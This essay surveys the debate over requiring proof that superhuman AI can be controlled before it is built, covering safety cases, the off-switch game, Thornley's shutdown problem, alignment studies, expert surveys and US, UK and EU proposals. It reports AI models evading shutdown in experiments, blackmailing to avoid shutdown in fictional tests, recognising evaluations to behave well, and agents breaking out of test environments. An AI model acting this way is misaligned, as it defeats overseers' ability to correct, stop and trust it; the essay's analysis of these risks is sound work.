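A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain has required one for every offshore oil platform since the 1990s, after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. In 2024 Joshua Clymer and colleagues proposed the same approach for AI, and Britain's AI Security Institute has promoted it. A developer might argue that its system is too weak to cause a catastrophe, that outside restraints would stop it, or that it would behave well even without them. A developer could hardly argue that a superhuman system is too weak, so it would have to rely on the other two arguments.

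A bad safety case can make people feel safer than they are. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The official review found that its safety case had missed the danger, partly because the writers assumed from the start that the plane was safe. Outside reviewers reduce this problem if they can see the evidence and have no stake in the outcome.

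The Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement demands broad scientific consensus, which is a way of judging evidence more than a separate kind of evidence. Requiring consensus would protect the public from a company that had convinced only itself that its system could be controlled. But experts can agree and be wrong, and somebody has to decide who counts as an expert and how many may dissent. The closest existing body to one that could make this judgement is the group of about 100 experts, led by Yoshua Bengio, who write the International AI Safety Report. They summarise research for governments and don't rule on whether a particular system is safe.

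In the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll, 71% of voters supported mandatory safety testing before release and 13% opposed it. Tests can reveal faults, but passing them proves little about rare ones. If a system passes *n* independent tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* (at 95% confidence). It would have to pass about 3,000 tests without a failure to support a claim that the rate is below one in 1,000, and about 3 million to support a claim that it is below one in a million. Even then, the claim would hold only for situations like those tested.

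An off switch, which 86% of voters in the same poll wanted, would show only that people can stop a system once they decide to. It wouldn't help if they noticed the problem too late, or if the system had copied itself to computers elsewhere. People might also hesitate to use it on a system that ran hospitals and power stations.

The safety case is the most realistic of these standards for a law to adopt, because the developer can use proofs, tests and off switches as evidence but must explain the gaps in each.

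### Why a good record may not carry over

Results from weak systems can be misleading, since a weak system may be controllable only because it is weak. In *The shutdown problem*, the philosopher Thornley (2024) gives the example of MuZero, a game-playing AI from DeepMind. People can always shut MuZero down because it doesn't know that they can and has no way to stop them. A thousand shutdowns of MuZero would be no evidence that people could shut down a system that knew about its off switch and could disable it.

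*Giving AIs safe motivations* (Carlsmith, 2025) uses the term "dangerous inputs" for situations in which an AI could successfully go rogue. Developers can't safely test a superhuman system by giving it a real chance to escape, so they have to test it where escape is impossible and hope that its good behaviour carries over to dangerous inputs.

Some researchers have tried to work out how likely a trained system is to avoid being shut down. In 2023 Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár assumed that training puts no limits on how a system values situations it has never met. They constructed new situations in which most of the goals consistent with the system's training would favour avoiding shutdown. Thorstad finds the assumption implausible. He argues that a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake won't steal an albino snake just because it has never seen one.

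He is right that existing models apply what they learn to new cases, but gaining the power to escape is a bigger change than meeting a snake of another colour. A model that behaves well while it is unable to escape may or may not do so once it is able.

Developers can fake an opportunity to misbehave, for example by giving a model made-up emails and a chance to blackmail someone, but this works only if the model doesn't recognise that it is being tested. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% for misbehaviour on the company's tests in 2025, but according to *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk by a researcher at Google DeepMind, the model had recognised when it was being tested.

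Anthropic had also trained this model on invented scenarios much like one of its tests. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model's blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations unlike its training scenarios, the model still misbehaved far more often than later Claude models.

Passing a test is much weaker evidence that a system will behave well if the system can recognise the test. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a system would misbehave if it could get away with it, and that a test catches 95% of such systems. If the system passes, the chance falls to about 1%. But if a system that would misbehave recognises the test nine times out of ten, and behaves well whenever it does, a pass lowers the chance only to about 18%. A failed test is still informative, since a system has little reason to fake bad behaviour.

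### The off-switch game

People can switch a system off only if it hasn't prevented them from doing so, so researchers have studied when a system would have reason to leave its off switch alone. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues imagine a robot that tries to do what is best for a person but isn't sure what that is. The robot is considering an action. It can act without asking, propose the action and wait, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. If it waits, the person either allows the action or switches the robot off.

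Suppose a robot is considering an action worth +10 with probability 0.7 and −10 with probability 0.3. Acting without asking is worth 4 on average (7 − 3). If the person blocks only bad actions, asking is worth 7, because the robot keeps the gains and avoids the losses. The robot therefore does best by letting the person switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot like this never does better by bypassing a person who always decides correctly.

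But people make mistakes. If the person errs 30% of the time, they allow only 70% of the good actions, which adds 4.9, and 30% of the bad ones, which subtracts 0.9. Asking is then worth 4, the same as acting alone.

| How often the person errs | Value of asking if the robot is 70% sure | Value of asking if the robot is 90% sure |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 7 | 9 |
| 10% | 6 | 8 |
| 20% | 5 | 7 |
| 30% | 4 | 6 |
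| 40% | 3 | 5 |
| *Value of acting without asking* | *4* | *8* |

When the possible gain and loss are equal, as here, the robot has reason to ask only if the person's error rate is lower than the chance that the action is bad. A robot that is 99% sure would defer only to someone who errs less than 1% of the time. This is a problem for controlling superhuman AI, which may be more confident than people and right more often. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that deferring is sometimes wrong. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to nursery shouldn't offer the child an off switch. A superhuman system might likewise judge adults too unreliable to defer to.

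The result is more encouraging when a mistake would be catastrophic. Suppose the robot assigns a 99% chance that an action is worth +10 and a 1% chance that it is worth −1,000. On average, acting alone is then slightly worse than doing nothing, and asking is the best choice unless the person errs at least about half the time. A system that accounted for the possibility of disaster would therefore have good reason to accept correction even from fallible people.

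*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) points out that a robot can also be too uncertain, asking so often that it would be of little use.

Even an ideal robot and an ideal person may do better if the robot sometimes doesn't ask first. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) gives the example of an AI assistant with code for deleting files. The assistant knows whether the code was written for the old or the new version of an operating system, but only the owner knows which version the computer runs. Code for the old version does little harm on the new one, but code for the new version crashes a computer running the old one.

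With the payoffs in the example, the owner gains 1 on average if the assistant always asks. If it runs old-style code without asking and asks only about new-style code, the owner gains 1.75, because the owner can now tell from the question that the code is the risky kind. The example assumes that the assistant can't say which code it has. A real assistant could, but a superhuman system might know many things that it couldn't explain to people in time.

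The game's most important assumption is that the robot wants what is best for the person. Developers can't yet make sure a robot does, so the game describes a goal more than a way to reach it.

### The shutdown problem and its critics

Thornley asks whether developers could build a system that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to cause or prevent the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He doesn't assume that those goals include helping. He proves three theorems suggesting that these requirements conflict, though each sounds easy on its own.

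Under conditions that seem harmless, a system that prefers its shutdown button pressed or unpressed will try to bring about the state it prefers. A system that distinguishes between outcomes well enough to be useful will often have such a preference. The more patient the system is, the more it will give up now to influence whether the button is pressed later. For example, an AI that manages a pension fund over 30 years needs patience to do the job, and that patience also makes it worthwhile to spend the first year protecting itself from shutdown.

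Thornley proposes building a system that has no preference between running for a longer or a shorter time. It would try to do well in whatever time it had, without trying to get more. Thorstad describes a 2026 experiment in which Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained simple agents to have no such preference. The agents collected coins on a grid and could press a button to delay their shutdown. They learned to choose almost at random between short and long games, and to collect nearly as many coins as possible in either.

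Thorstad objects that this makes a system less useful. These agents choose a shorter game half the time, even when it offers one coin and the longer game offers a thousand. Real projects often reward persistence, so a company might not want to sell such a system. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines Thornley's approach with the one used in the off-switch game. Its system is unsure what people want and leaves some outcomes unranked.

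Thorstad also doubts that the problem is as hard as Thornley suggests. His dog would rather eat the disgusting things it picks up, but it drops them when he asks. Similarly, a system might prefer to keep running until people ask it to stop, and then prefer to stop. An urgent request to stop is also evidence that something is about to go badly wrong. A system would ignore it only if it were badly confused about what people want or hardly cared, and Thorstad thinks nobody has shown that future systems will be like that. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) makes a related point about another well-known theorem, which implies that most possible goals favour avoiding shutdown. That result reveals little about the goals a particular system has.

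Experiments offer some support to both sides. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 leading models maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. As Thorstad reports, the three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) got round the shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. Telling the models to allow the shutdown cut the rate to 2% for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind explained to three models exactly how to comply, the resistance disappeared. The models may have resisted because they were confused about which instruction mattered more, rather than to protect themselves.

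The control-first condition requires the developer to show that a system can be controlled. Thorstad makes a good case that neither the theorems nor the experiments show that superhuman AI would resist shutdown, but this lack of evidence doesn't show that it would comply. A system that complies only when the instructions are clear enough is not yet under reliable control.

Thorstad's reply and the off-switch game also rely on the system caring about what people want, while Thornley's solution relies on it not caring how long it runs. All three depend on the system's inclinations, but control in the strict sense means that people can stop a system whatever it is inclined to do. If a superhuman system could defeat any physical restraint, a developer could show control only by showing that the system was aligned at least enough to let people stop it.

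### Where alignment research stands in 2026

Researchers have become better at reducing bad behaviour they already know about. Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic studied fictional dilemmas in which a model could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid shutdown. They trained Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations, which cut its misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. Examples in which the AI also reasoned well about its values cut the rate to about 3%, and a larger set of them cut it to about 1%.

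Training on quite different examples, in which a user faced the dilemma and the model gave advice, worked just as well with one twenty-eighth as much data. A model trained this way also did better on a separate audit of its general behaviour. Training Claude on documents about its principles and on stories about well-behaved AI helped too, cutting blackmail from 65% to 19% in one experiment. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching a model why some actions are better can be more effective than only showing it what to do.

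This is real progress on whether good behaviour carries over to new situations. But the new situations were other tests, and the models were far from superhuman. A 1% failure rate would be alarming in a system whose failures could be catastrophic.

Seven months later, Jack Lindsey, who works on interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) at Anthropic, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". He reports that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with Kutasov and colleagues' finding that some methods carry over and others don't, but it shows that Anthropic can't yet count on its training to carry over.

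Kutasov and colleagues also found that adding variety to safety training improved behaviour. But varied training may strengthen whatever lesson the tasks share, even a bad one. In reinforcement learning, a model learns by earning rewards, so it might learn to seek reward for its own sake. It might then behave well only while good behaviour was rewarded.

AI may speed up research on controlling AI. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten known faults, including deception and flattery. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. These methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. But the agents could measure their progress because each fault already had a public test, and nobody has a test for whether a superhuman system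 would accept correction when it didn't have to.

Looking inside a model could eventually show whether it is merely behaving well for a test. Researchers disagree about how close this is. Smith, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, explains that Google DeepMind's team has turned from trying to reverse-engineer models completely to more practical goals. Cammarata, of the AI company Goodfire, is more hopeful. The informal essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that researchers can now understand most neurons (the small units of a network) even in very large models. Even if that is right, researchers could understand a model's parts without being able to predict what the whole model will do, just as a biologist can understand nerve cells without knowing how someone will vote.

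### What researchers think of the risk

For more than 50 years, AI researchers have disagreed about the risk of losing control of AI. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) describes a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists from the early 1970s. Of those who answered a question about machines taking over human affairs, about half called the risk negligible and most of the others called it substantial.

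In a survey Müller and Bostrom ran in 2012 and 2013, the 170 respondents gave an average 18% chance that human-level AI would lead to an existential catastrophe. The average was 24% among people who had attended conferences on general AI, but 8% among the most cited AI researchers.

Later, larger surveys of researchers, such as the one Jones cites, gave median estimates of 5% or 10%. In a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, the 10% figure came from a question specifically about losing control of advanced AI, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. A few very high answers hardly affect a median, so these figures don't show that worry had fallen since Müller and Bostrom's survey.

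In late 2023, AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers and asked about alignment. About 57% said it was harder than other problems in AI, and 54% called it a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. Most didn't think that working on it was more valuable at the time than working on other problems. The survey took place before AI agents broke out of test environments in 2026, and opinion may have changed since.

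In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Two senior colleagues publicly supported parts of his warning. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that leaders of OpenAI had also warned, days earlier, that AI was entering an uncontrollable phase.

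Hubinger, writing as evhub (2025), called most current language models "pretty well aligned" in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, but said he was still very worried about the future. His view fits the evidence from tests, which is encouraging about existing models but of little use for judging much stronger ones.

Statements by AI company staff who speak out are good evidence about whether their company has a way to show that it could control superintelligence. If Anthropic had one, the head of its alignment science team would presumably know about it. These statements may not represent the views of staff in general, because the people who speak out are not a random sample, and safety researchers may have chosen their jobs because they were already worried.

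Experts and the public disagree more about AI's benefits than about its oversight. In 2024, Pew Research Center asked 5,410 US adults and 1,013 AI experts, whom it found through conferences, many of the same questions. Among the experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. But 56% of experts and 58% of the public worried that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, and 55% of experts and 59% of the public had little or no confidence in US companies to develop it responsibly. Pew didn't ask whether companies should have to show that they can control superhuman AI before building it, so we can't tell from the survey whether experts share the public's view on that.

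### Who should judge

Not all Americans share the general preference for international scientific organisations and national regulators as judges of superhuman AI. In Bryson Gillette's 2025 survey, people's choices varied with how much they knew about AI's abilities.

| Score on the quiz about AI's abilities | First choice to decide on superhuman AI | Second choice |
|---|---|---|
| High | International scientific organisations | Independent scientific organisations |
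| Moderate | National regulators | International scientific organisations |
| Low | The companies developing it | National regulators |

AI researchers' preferences are similar to those of the high scorers. In a 2019 survey of 524 people who had published at leading AI conferences, Baobao Zhang and colleagues found high trust in international and scientific organisations to shape AI in the public interest, and moderate trust in most Western technology companies.

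Companies that judge their own evidence have a conflict of interest, since they profit if they conclude that the system can be controlled. But independent scientists would need access to the system and its training data, which companies guard closely, and many of the best-qualified people work for those companies or used to. A national regulator could demand access by law, but it might go easy on a company that it saw as the country's best hope of beating a rival. An international body would be less likely to do this, but governments would have to agree to let it in.

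The job could also be split between a legislature, which would set a limit on the risk, and scientists, who would decide whether a system meets it. Scientists can estimate a risk but have no special authority on how much of it is acceptable.

The rules would still have to specify what happens when the judges disagree. In 2021 the US Food and Drug Administration approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab, although almost none of its outside advisers thought the evidence showed that the drug worked. The agency could do this because its advisers only make recommendations.

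## Which laws and company decisions would meet the demand, and which exist?

No law in force in the US, Britain or the European Union requires developers to show that they can control superhuman AI before they build it. Bills introduced in Washington and London in September 2026 would forbid anyone to build it, but neither is likely to pass. Some AI companies have promised to hold back dangerous systems, but each decides when its promise applies.

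### From a permanent ban to no special rules

A rule has to apply before training starts to satisfy the control-first condition, since a system could escape before its developer releases it.

Senator Sanders and Representative Casar want a permanent ban on superhuman AI, while the Future of Life Institute wants a ban that could be lifted with scientific consensus and public support. The AI Futures Project, a US group that forecasts AI progress, wants a pause. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, has proposed mandatory federal testing. President Trump has favoured voluntary commitments, such as the pact that AI companies signed at the White House in September.

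| Policy | Who proposes it | Does it require control before building? | What enforcement needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent ban | Sanders and Casar | It goes further, since showing control wouldn't lift it | A definition, a measurable threshold, inspection and agreement between countries, all without end |
| Conditional ban | Future of Life Institute | Yes | The same, plus somebody to judge whether developers have met the condition |
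| Pause | AI Futures Project | Only while it lasts | A limit on training, inspection of data centres and agreement between countries |
| Required approval before release | Sanders and Casar, for advanced AI below the superhuman level | No, unless regulators also approve development | A threshold for which models need approval, and a regulator with access to them |
| Voluntary testing and commitments | The Trump administration | No | Nothing, since companies can withdraw |
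| No special rules | Trump, in some of his statements | No | Nothing |

Hawley's bill falls between required approval and voluntary testing. Legisletter's *S. 2938*, an unofficial summary, describes a Department of Energy programme that would test the most powerful models for dangerous behaviour and fine companies that don't comply at least $1 million a day. However, a company could cooperate fully and get alarming results, and it would still have built the system.

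A US bill to halt the construction of new AI data centres shows how easy it is to overlook the difference between building AI and releasing it. *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026) quotes the Future of Life Institute's call for a conditional ban on superintelligence. But according to Gizmodo, the halt would end once Congress passed laws that met a list of conditions. The safety condition is government approval before release, and the others cover electricity prices, the climate and jobs. Congress could meet them all without requiring anyone to show that they could control an AI system before building it.

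Any ban on building smarter-than-human AI also needs a definition that can be applied before the system exists. Nobody can test whether a system outperforms people until somebody has trained it, and by then the ban has failed. Legislators therefore look for something they can measure earlier, usually the amount of computation used in training.

The proposed limits differ by a factor of 100. MIRI's researchers would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ operations. The pause in the Sanders-Casar bill starts at 10²⁵, and Hawley's bill applies above 10²⁶, according to the bill tracker Congress Docket. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly what a leading chip from 2022 manages in training. To perform 10²⁵ operations, it needs

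10²⁵ / (10⁴ × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10⁶ seconds

or about 29 days. It would reach MIRI's limit in three days and Hawley's in about 290.

Such a site draws about 14 megawatts, as much as 12,000 American homes, so inspectors would have a good chance of finding it. MIRI's limit would be harder to enforce, because a developer could reach it in a month with only 1,000 chips. Regulators would also have to keep lowering any limit, since better training methods let developers build more capable systems with the same computation.

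Inspectors in one country can't stop a developer in another. Fudan University, in Shanghai, describes a proposal for a pause that would take effect only if leading laboratories in several countries stopped together and each could verify that the others had stopped. Rules on releasing AI depend less on international agreement, because a country can keep an unapproved foreign product off its own market.

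### The Sanders-Casar bill

Sanders and Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. Its definition of superintelligence changed between those dates. It is the most ambitious bill on superhuman AI that Congress has received.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary Sanders and Casar released with the announcement, defined superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, which would have included expert-level AI. The bill itself covers systems that beat human performance in most domains or tasks, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). It also covers any system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

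A system needs to meet only one of these tests to be illegal, so under the definition Stan reports, a superhuman system would be illegal even if it had a reliable off switch. Common Dreams' earlier description of the bill combined superhuman ability with resistance to shutdown, which left open whether such a system would be legal.

The bill therefore goes further than the condition most poll respondents endorsed. If researchers found a way to control superhuman AI and every expert accepted their evidence, the Future of Life Institute's prohibition could end if the public agreed, but the Sanders-Casar ban would continue until Congress repealed it. Data for Progress found 68% support for the ban and the pause together, but it didn't ask about a ban that would end once developers could show they could control the AI.

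The bill would immediately pause work on advanced AI that is below the superhuman level but trained with 10²⁵ or more operations. According to Stan, work could resume once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell such systems.

The pause would thus depend on the government setting up a department, not on anyone learning to control AI. A president could end the pause sooner by staffing the department quickly and writing weak rules, or prolong it by leaving posts empty.

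The rules that follow the pause come closer to the control-first condition. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that companies would have to submit plans before developing advanced AI and get final approval before releasing it to the public. If the department could reject a plan for lacking a convincing way to control the system, it would apply the condition to AI that is not yet superhuman. The department would also monitor systems throughout their life and supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as the ability to override a shutdown command.

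Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, which Sanders and Casar compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what they call the "corporate death penalty". The department would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, and the US would seek international agreements and use export controls to prevent other countries from building one.

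The most disputed part of the bill bans systems with any of six "precursor" characteristics. Casar's examples include deceiving people, helping to design weapons of mass destruction and modifying the system's own functions. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that another characteristic is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. The sponsors have said that existing models can automate research to build smarter AI.

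Reason concludes that the bill would outlaw the leading companies' current models, and the words it quotes support that reading. The non-profit evaluator METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because AI was helping with research. Casar has said that the bill wouldn't pause all AI systems, but a ban on AI that can deceive people could apply to many ordinary chatbots. Reason also notes that people could face criminal penalties for reckless or intentional violations. A researcher might risk prison over an ability that nobody knew a model would develop.

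*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that several current employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could turn out very well or very badly and that people shouldn't take that gamble. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who wasn't speaking for the company, expected the current path to end in an existential catastrophe. These few endorsements don't show what most AI workers think, but the employees had something to lose by speaking publicly.

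Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the AI safety group Alliance for Secure AI, credited Sanders and Casar with taking superintelligence seriously but called for "a more measured approach". The think tank ITIF (2026) called a ban on AI advances "a profound mistake" that would delay medical breakthroughs and deny families lower costs.

The bill was unlikely to pass. Republicans controlled both chambers of Congress, and legislators had struggled to agree even on much milder rules. In November, Casar proposed a "skinny bill" limited to recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs better AI. He thought it might attract some Republicans.

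In early December, Sanders told the Senate that AI was a national emergency and again called for legislation to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence (Giella, 2026, *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*). If the bill doesn't pass before a new Congress meets in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### President Trump's position

Trump's tone on AI risk softened during the autumn, but he still opposed strong regulation. On 14 September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, 2026). A week later he told the United Nations that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI. He also said that whoever wins superintelligence wins, and that the US was far ahead of China.

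In October, Trump announced a task force on AI, the "Super Intelligence Force", led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (*Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*, Washington Examiner, 2026). Putting an intelligence chief in charge suggests that the administration sees AI at least partly as a national security problem. But creating the task force didn't require any developer to show that it could control its AI.

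Early the next month he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the US far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management and that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). A requirement to show that an AI can be controlled before building it would surely count as robust regulation.

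### Rules in US states and the European Union

Some US states have gone further than the federal government, though Trump signed an order in December 2025 to limit state rules on AI. California's law on the most advanced models, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a plan for dealing with catastrophic risks, and to report serious safety incidents. The law's definition of catastrophic risk, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, covers the "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

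The word "development" means that a company's plan must deal with dangers that arise before release. The law's examples of catastrophic risk include a model that evades its developer's control. But the company writes its own plan, and California doesn't have to approve it before training begins. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered officials to speed up work on a state law that calls for independent oversight of AI companies.

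California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in August 2024. It would have barred developers from training the largest models until they could fully shut them down. Newsom vetoed it, arguing that a law aimed only at large, expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. The bill didn't require evidence that a shutdown would work against a system that resisted, so it would have only partly met the control-first condition.

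The European Union's AI Act also applies before release. Developers must notify the European Commission when they learn that training a model will take more than 10²⁵ operations, and must assess and reduce serious risks from the model's development as well as its use. The Commission can fine them up to 3% of their worldwide turnover.

The nearest thing to a control-first rule in Europe is a voluntary code that helps companies comply with the Act. It lists loss of control among the risks that companies must assess, and a company that signs it agrees to continue developing a model only if it finds the risks acceptable. But each company defines "acceptable" within the code's guidelines. Meta refused to sign it, though it still has to obey the Act.

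### Britain's bill and the "Manchester Compact"

The British government wants countries to agree that people must keep control of AI, but it has refused to ban superhuman AI in Britain. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced a bill to ban it on 8 September 2026. ControlAI, the group that commissioned the YouGov poll on superintelligence, drafted the bill.

According to Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, the bill would restrict AI that could seriously damage Britain's security because of its ability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" human authorities. This definition is based on a system's power over people rather than its intelligence. A superhuman system that only designed medicines might be legal, while a less capable one that could take over a power grid might not. A developer might not discover such an ability until after training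 the system, so the bill would also have the government monitor and restrict precursors to superintelligence.

The first stated purpose of ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* is "to achieve and maintain the effective prevention" of superintelligence in the UK. Like the Sanders-Casar ban, it goes beyond requiring proof of control first if nothing in it allows development after that proof. Violators could face large fines or prison, and the government would have a duty to seek a worldwide ban.

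More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support the bill and to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 to pursue an international agreement. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*), though ministers were open to narrower measures against national security risks (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). Backbench bills very rarely become law without government support.

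Burnham took up the international part of the request in a speech on 30 November, which his office published as *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). He called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon reach a tipping point at which it improves itself without human direction. He plans to use the G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses.

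The speech endorsed keeping humans in control of AI but did not adopt the condition that developers know how to control superhuman AI before building it. Countries could sign a promise to keep humans in control while their companies built superhuman AI without yet knowing how to control it. Independent checks could change that if they took place before training and somebody could act on a bad result. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham indicated international principles should come before a British AI law, so a binding British rule may not come soon.

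### What companies have promised

Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI are working towards AI smarter than humans, and some of their leaders doubt that people could control it. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November that it was "hard to imagine" humanity keeping control over fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement or over a superintelligence 1,000 times smarter than humans in every field.

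Leading companies publish safety frameworks, which set out the abilities that would make a model dangerous and the precautions the company would then take. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, has two thresholds. A model with "High" ability in an area such as biological weapons needs safeguards before release. A model with "Critical" ability also needs safeguards during development, and OpenAI says it will halt further work until it has specified them.

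One of OpenAI's "Critical" thresholds is fully automated AI research. A company could show it had reached this threshold by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustaining that speed for several months. If the company noticed in time, a halt at this point would come before most of the dangers campaigners fear. But OpenAI can relax its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, so its promise is weakest in the kind of race that worries people.

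Google DeepMind's framework, as revised in September 2025, deals with control more directly, covering models that might interfere with people's ability to direct, change or shut them down. After training a model that reaches one of the framework's thresholds, DeepMind reviews the safety case for it before releasing it, and in some cases before using it widely inside the company.

In 2023 Anthropic promised not to train more capable models unless it already had adequate safety measures for them, a promise much like the control-first condition. Time magazine reported in February 2026 that the company had dropped this promise, partly because stopping while others continued would let less careful competitors take the lead. Voluntary promises like this one guarantee little, since the company that makes them can also cancel them.

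Anthropic's revised policy has a threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI research. In a securities filing on 10 November 2026, the company said it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models, not what it had seen in existing ones. Meeting the threshold did not halt all development.

Later that month Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to his statement, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the company did so because it had decided that training its next generation of models required "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time". Amodei said that no safety or security incident had prompted the decision.

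This is the clearest recent case of a leading company requiring itself to meet a standard before building a model. But the company chose the standard and will judge whether it has met it. It also gave an expected restart date at the outset, which makes sense only if it was already fairly confident of meeting the standard by then. The standard was for the next model, which might not be smarter than humans.

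Anthropic's six-week training delay may have little effect on when dangerous AI arrives. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives a median estimate from the AI Futures Project that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by two to three days, or 5% to 7% of the six weeks. A small effect is plausible because Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research and its competitors haven't stopped. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both can be right, since Anthropic could lose its place in the race without the race slowing much.

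The estimate for the training delay doesn't include other steps Anthropic took at the same time. It paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. It will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable AI. According to a comment under StanislavKrym's post, the company is moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety. If they succeed, their work could reduce the risk more than the delay does.

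Amodei also wants the law to constrain his competitors. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists Amodei's five proposed principles: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators with the same kind of access as employees, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and measures to pace development. A speed limit would apply during development, so it comes closer to the control-first condition than rules on release do. But a company could still reach superhuman AI slowly without ever showing that it could control such a system.

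Lifland argues that this plan is too modest. He thinks reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slower development, and that the US lead over China is far too short to allow that. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, he would resume as slowly as the US could without losing to China.

After an earlier temporary slowdown at Anthropic, former OpenAI employee Steven Adler told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" and not just "ad hoc decisions to slow down". OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the July letter in which AI workers asked the US government to help pace development, according to headlines collected by The AI Daily Brief.

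### Why majority support has produced little law

The simplest explanation is that few people vote on the issue. Only 4% of voters named AI as one of the country's two biggest issues in June 2026, so a legislator risks very little by ignoring the majority who want to know how to control superintelligence before it is built. More voters care about data centres because they can see the effects, such as electricity bills and noise, and in November they approved dozens of local measures against the centres. Local governments also had the power to act on data centres on their own, whereas a town council can do nothing useful about superintelligence.

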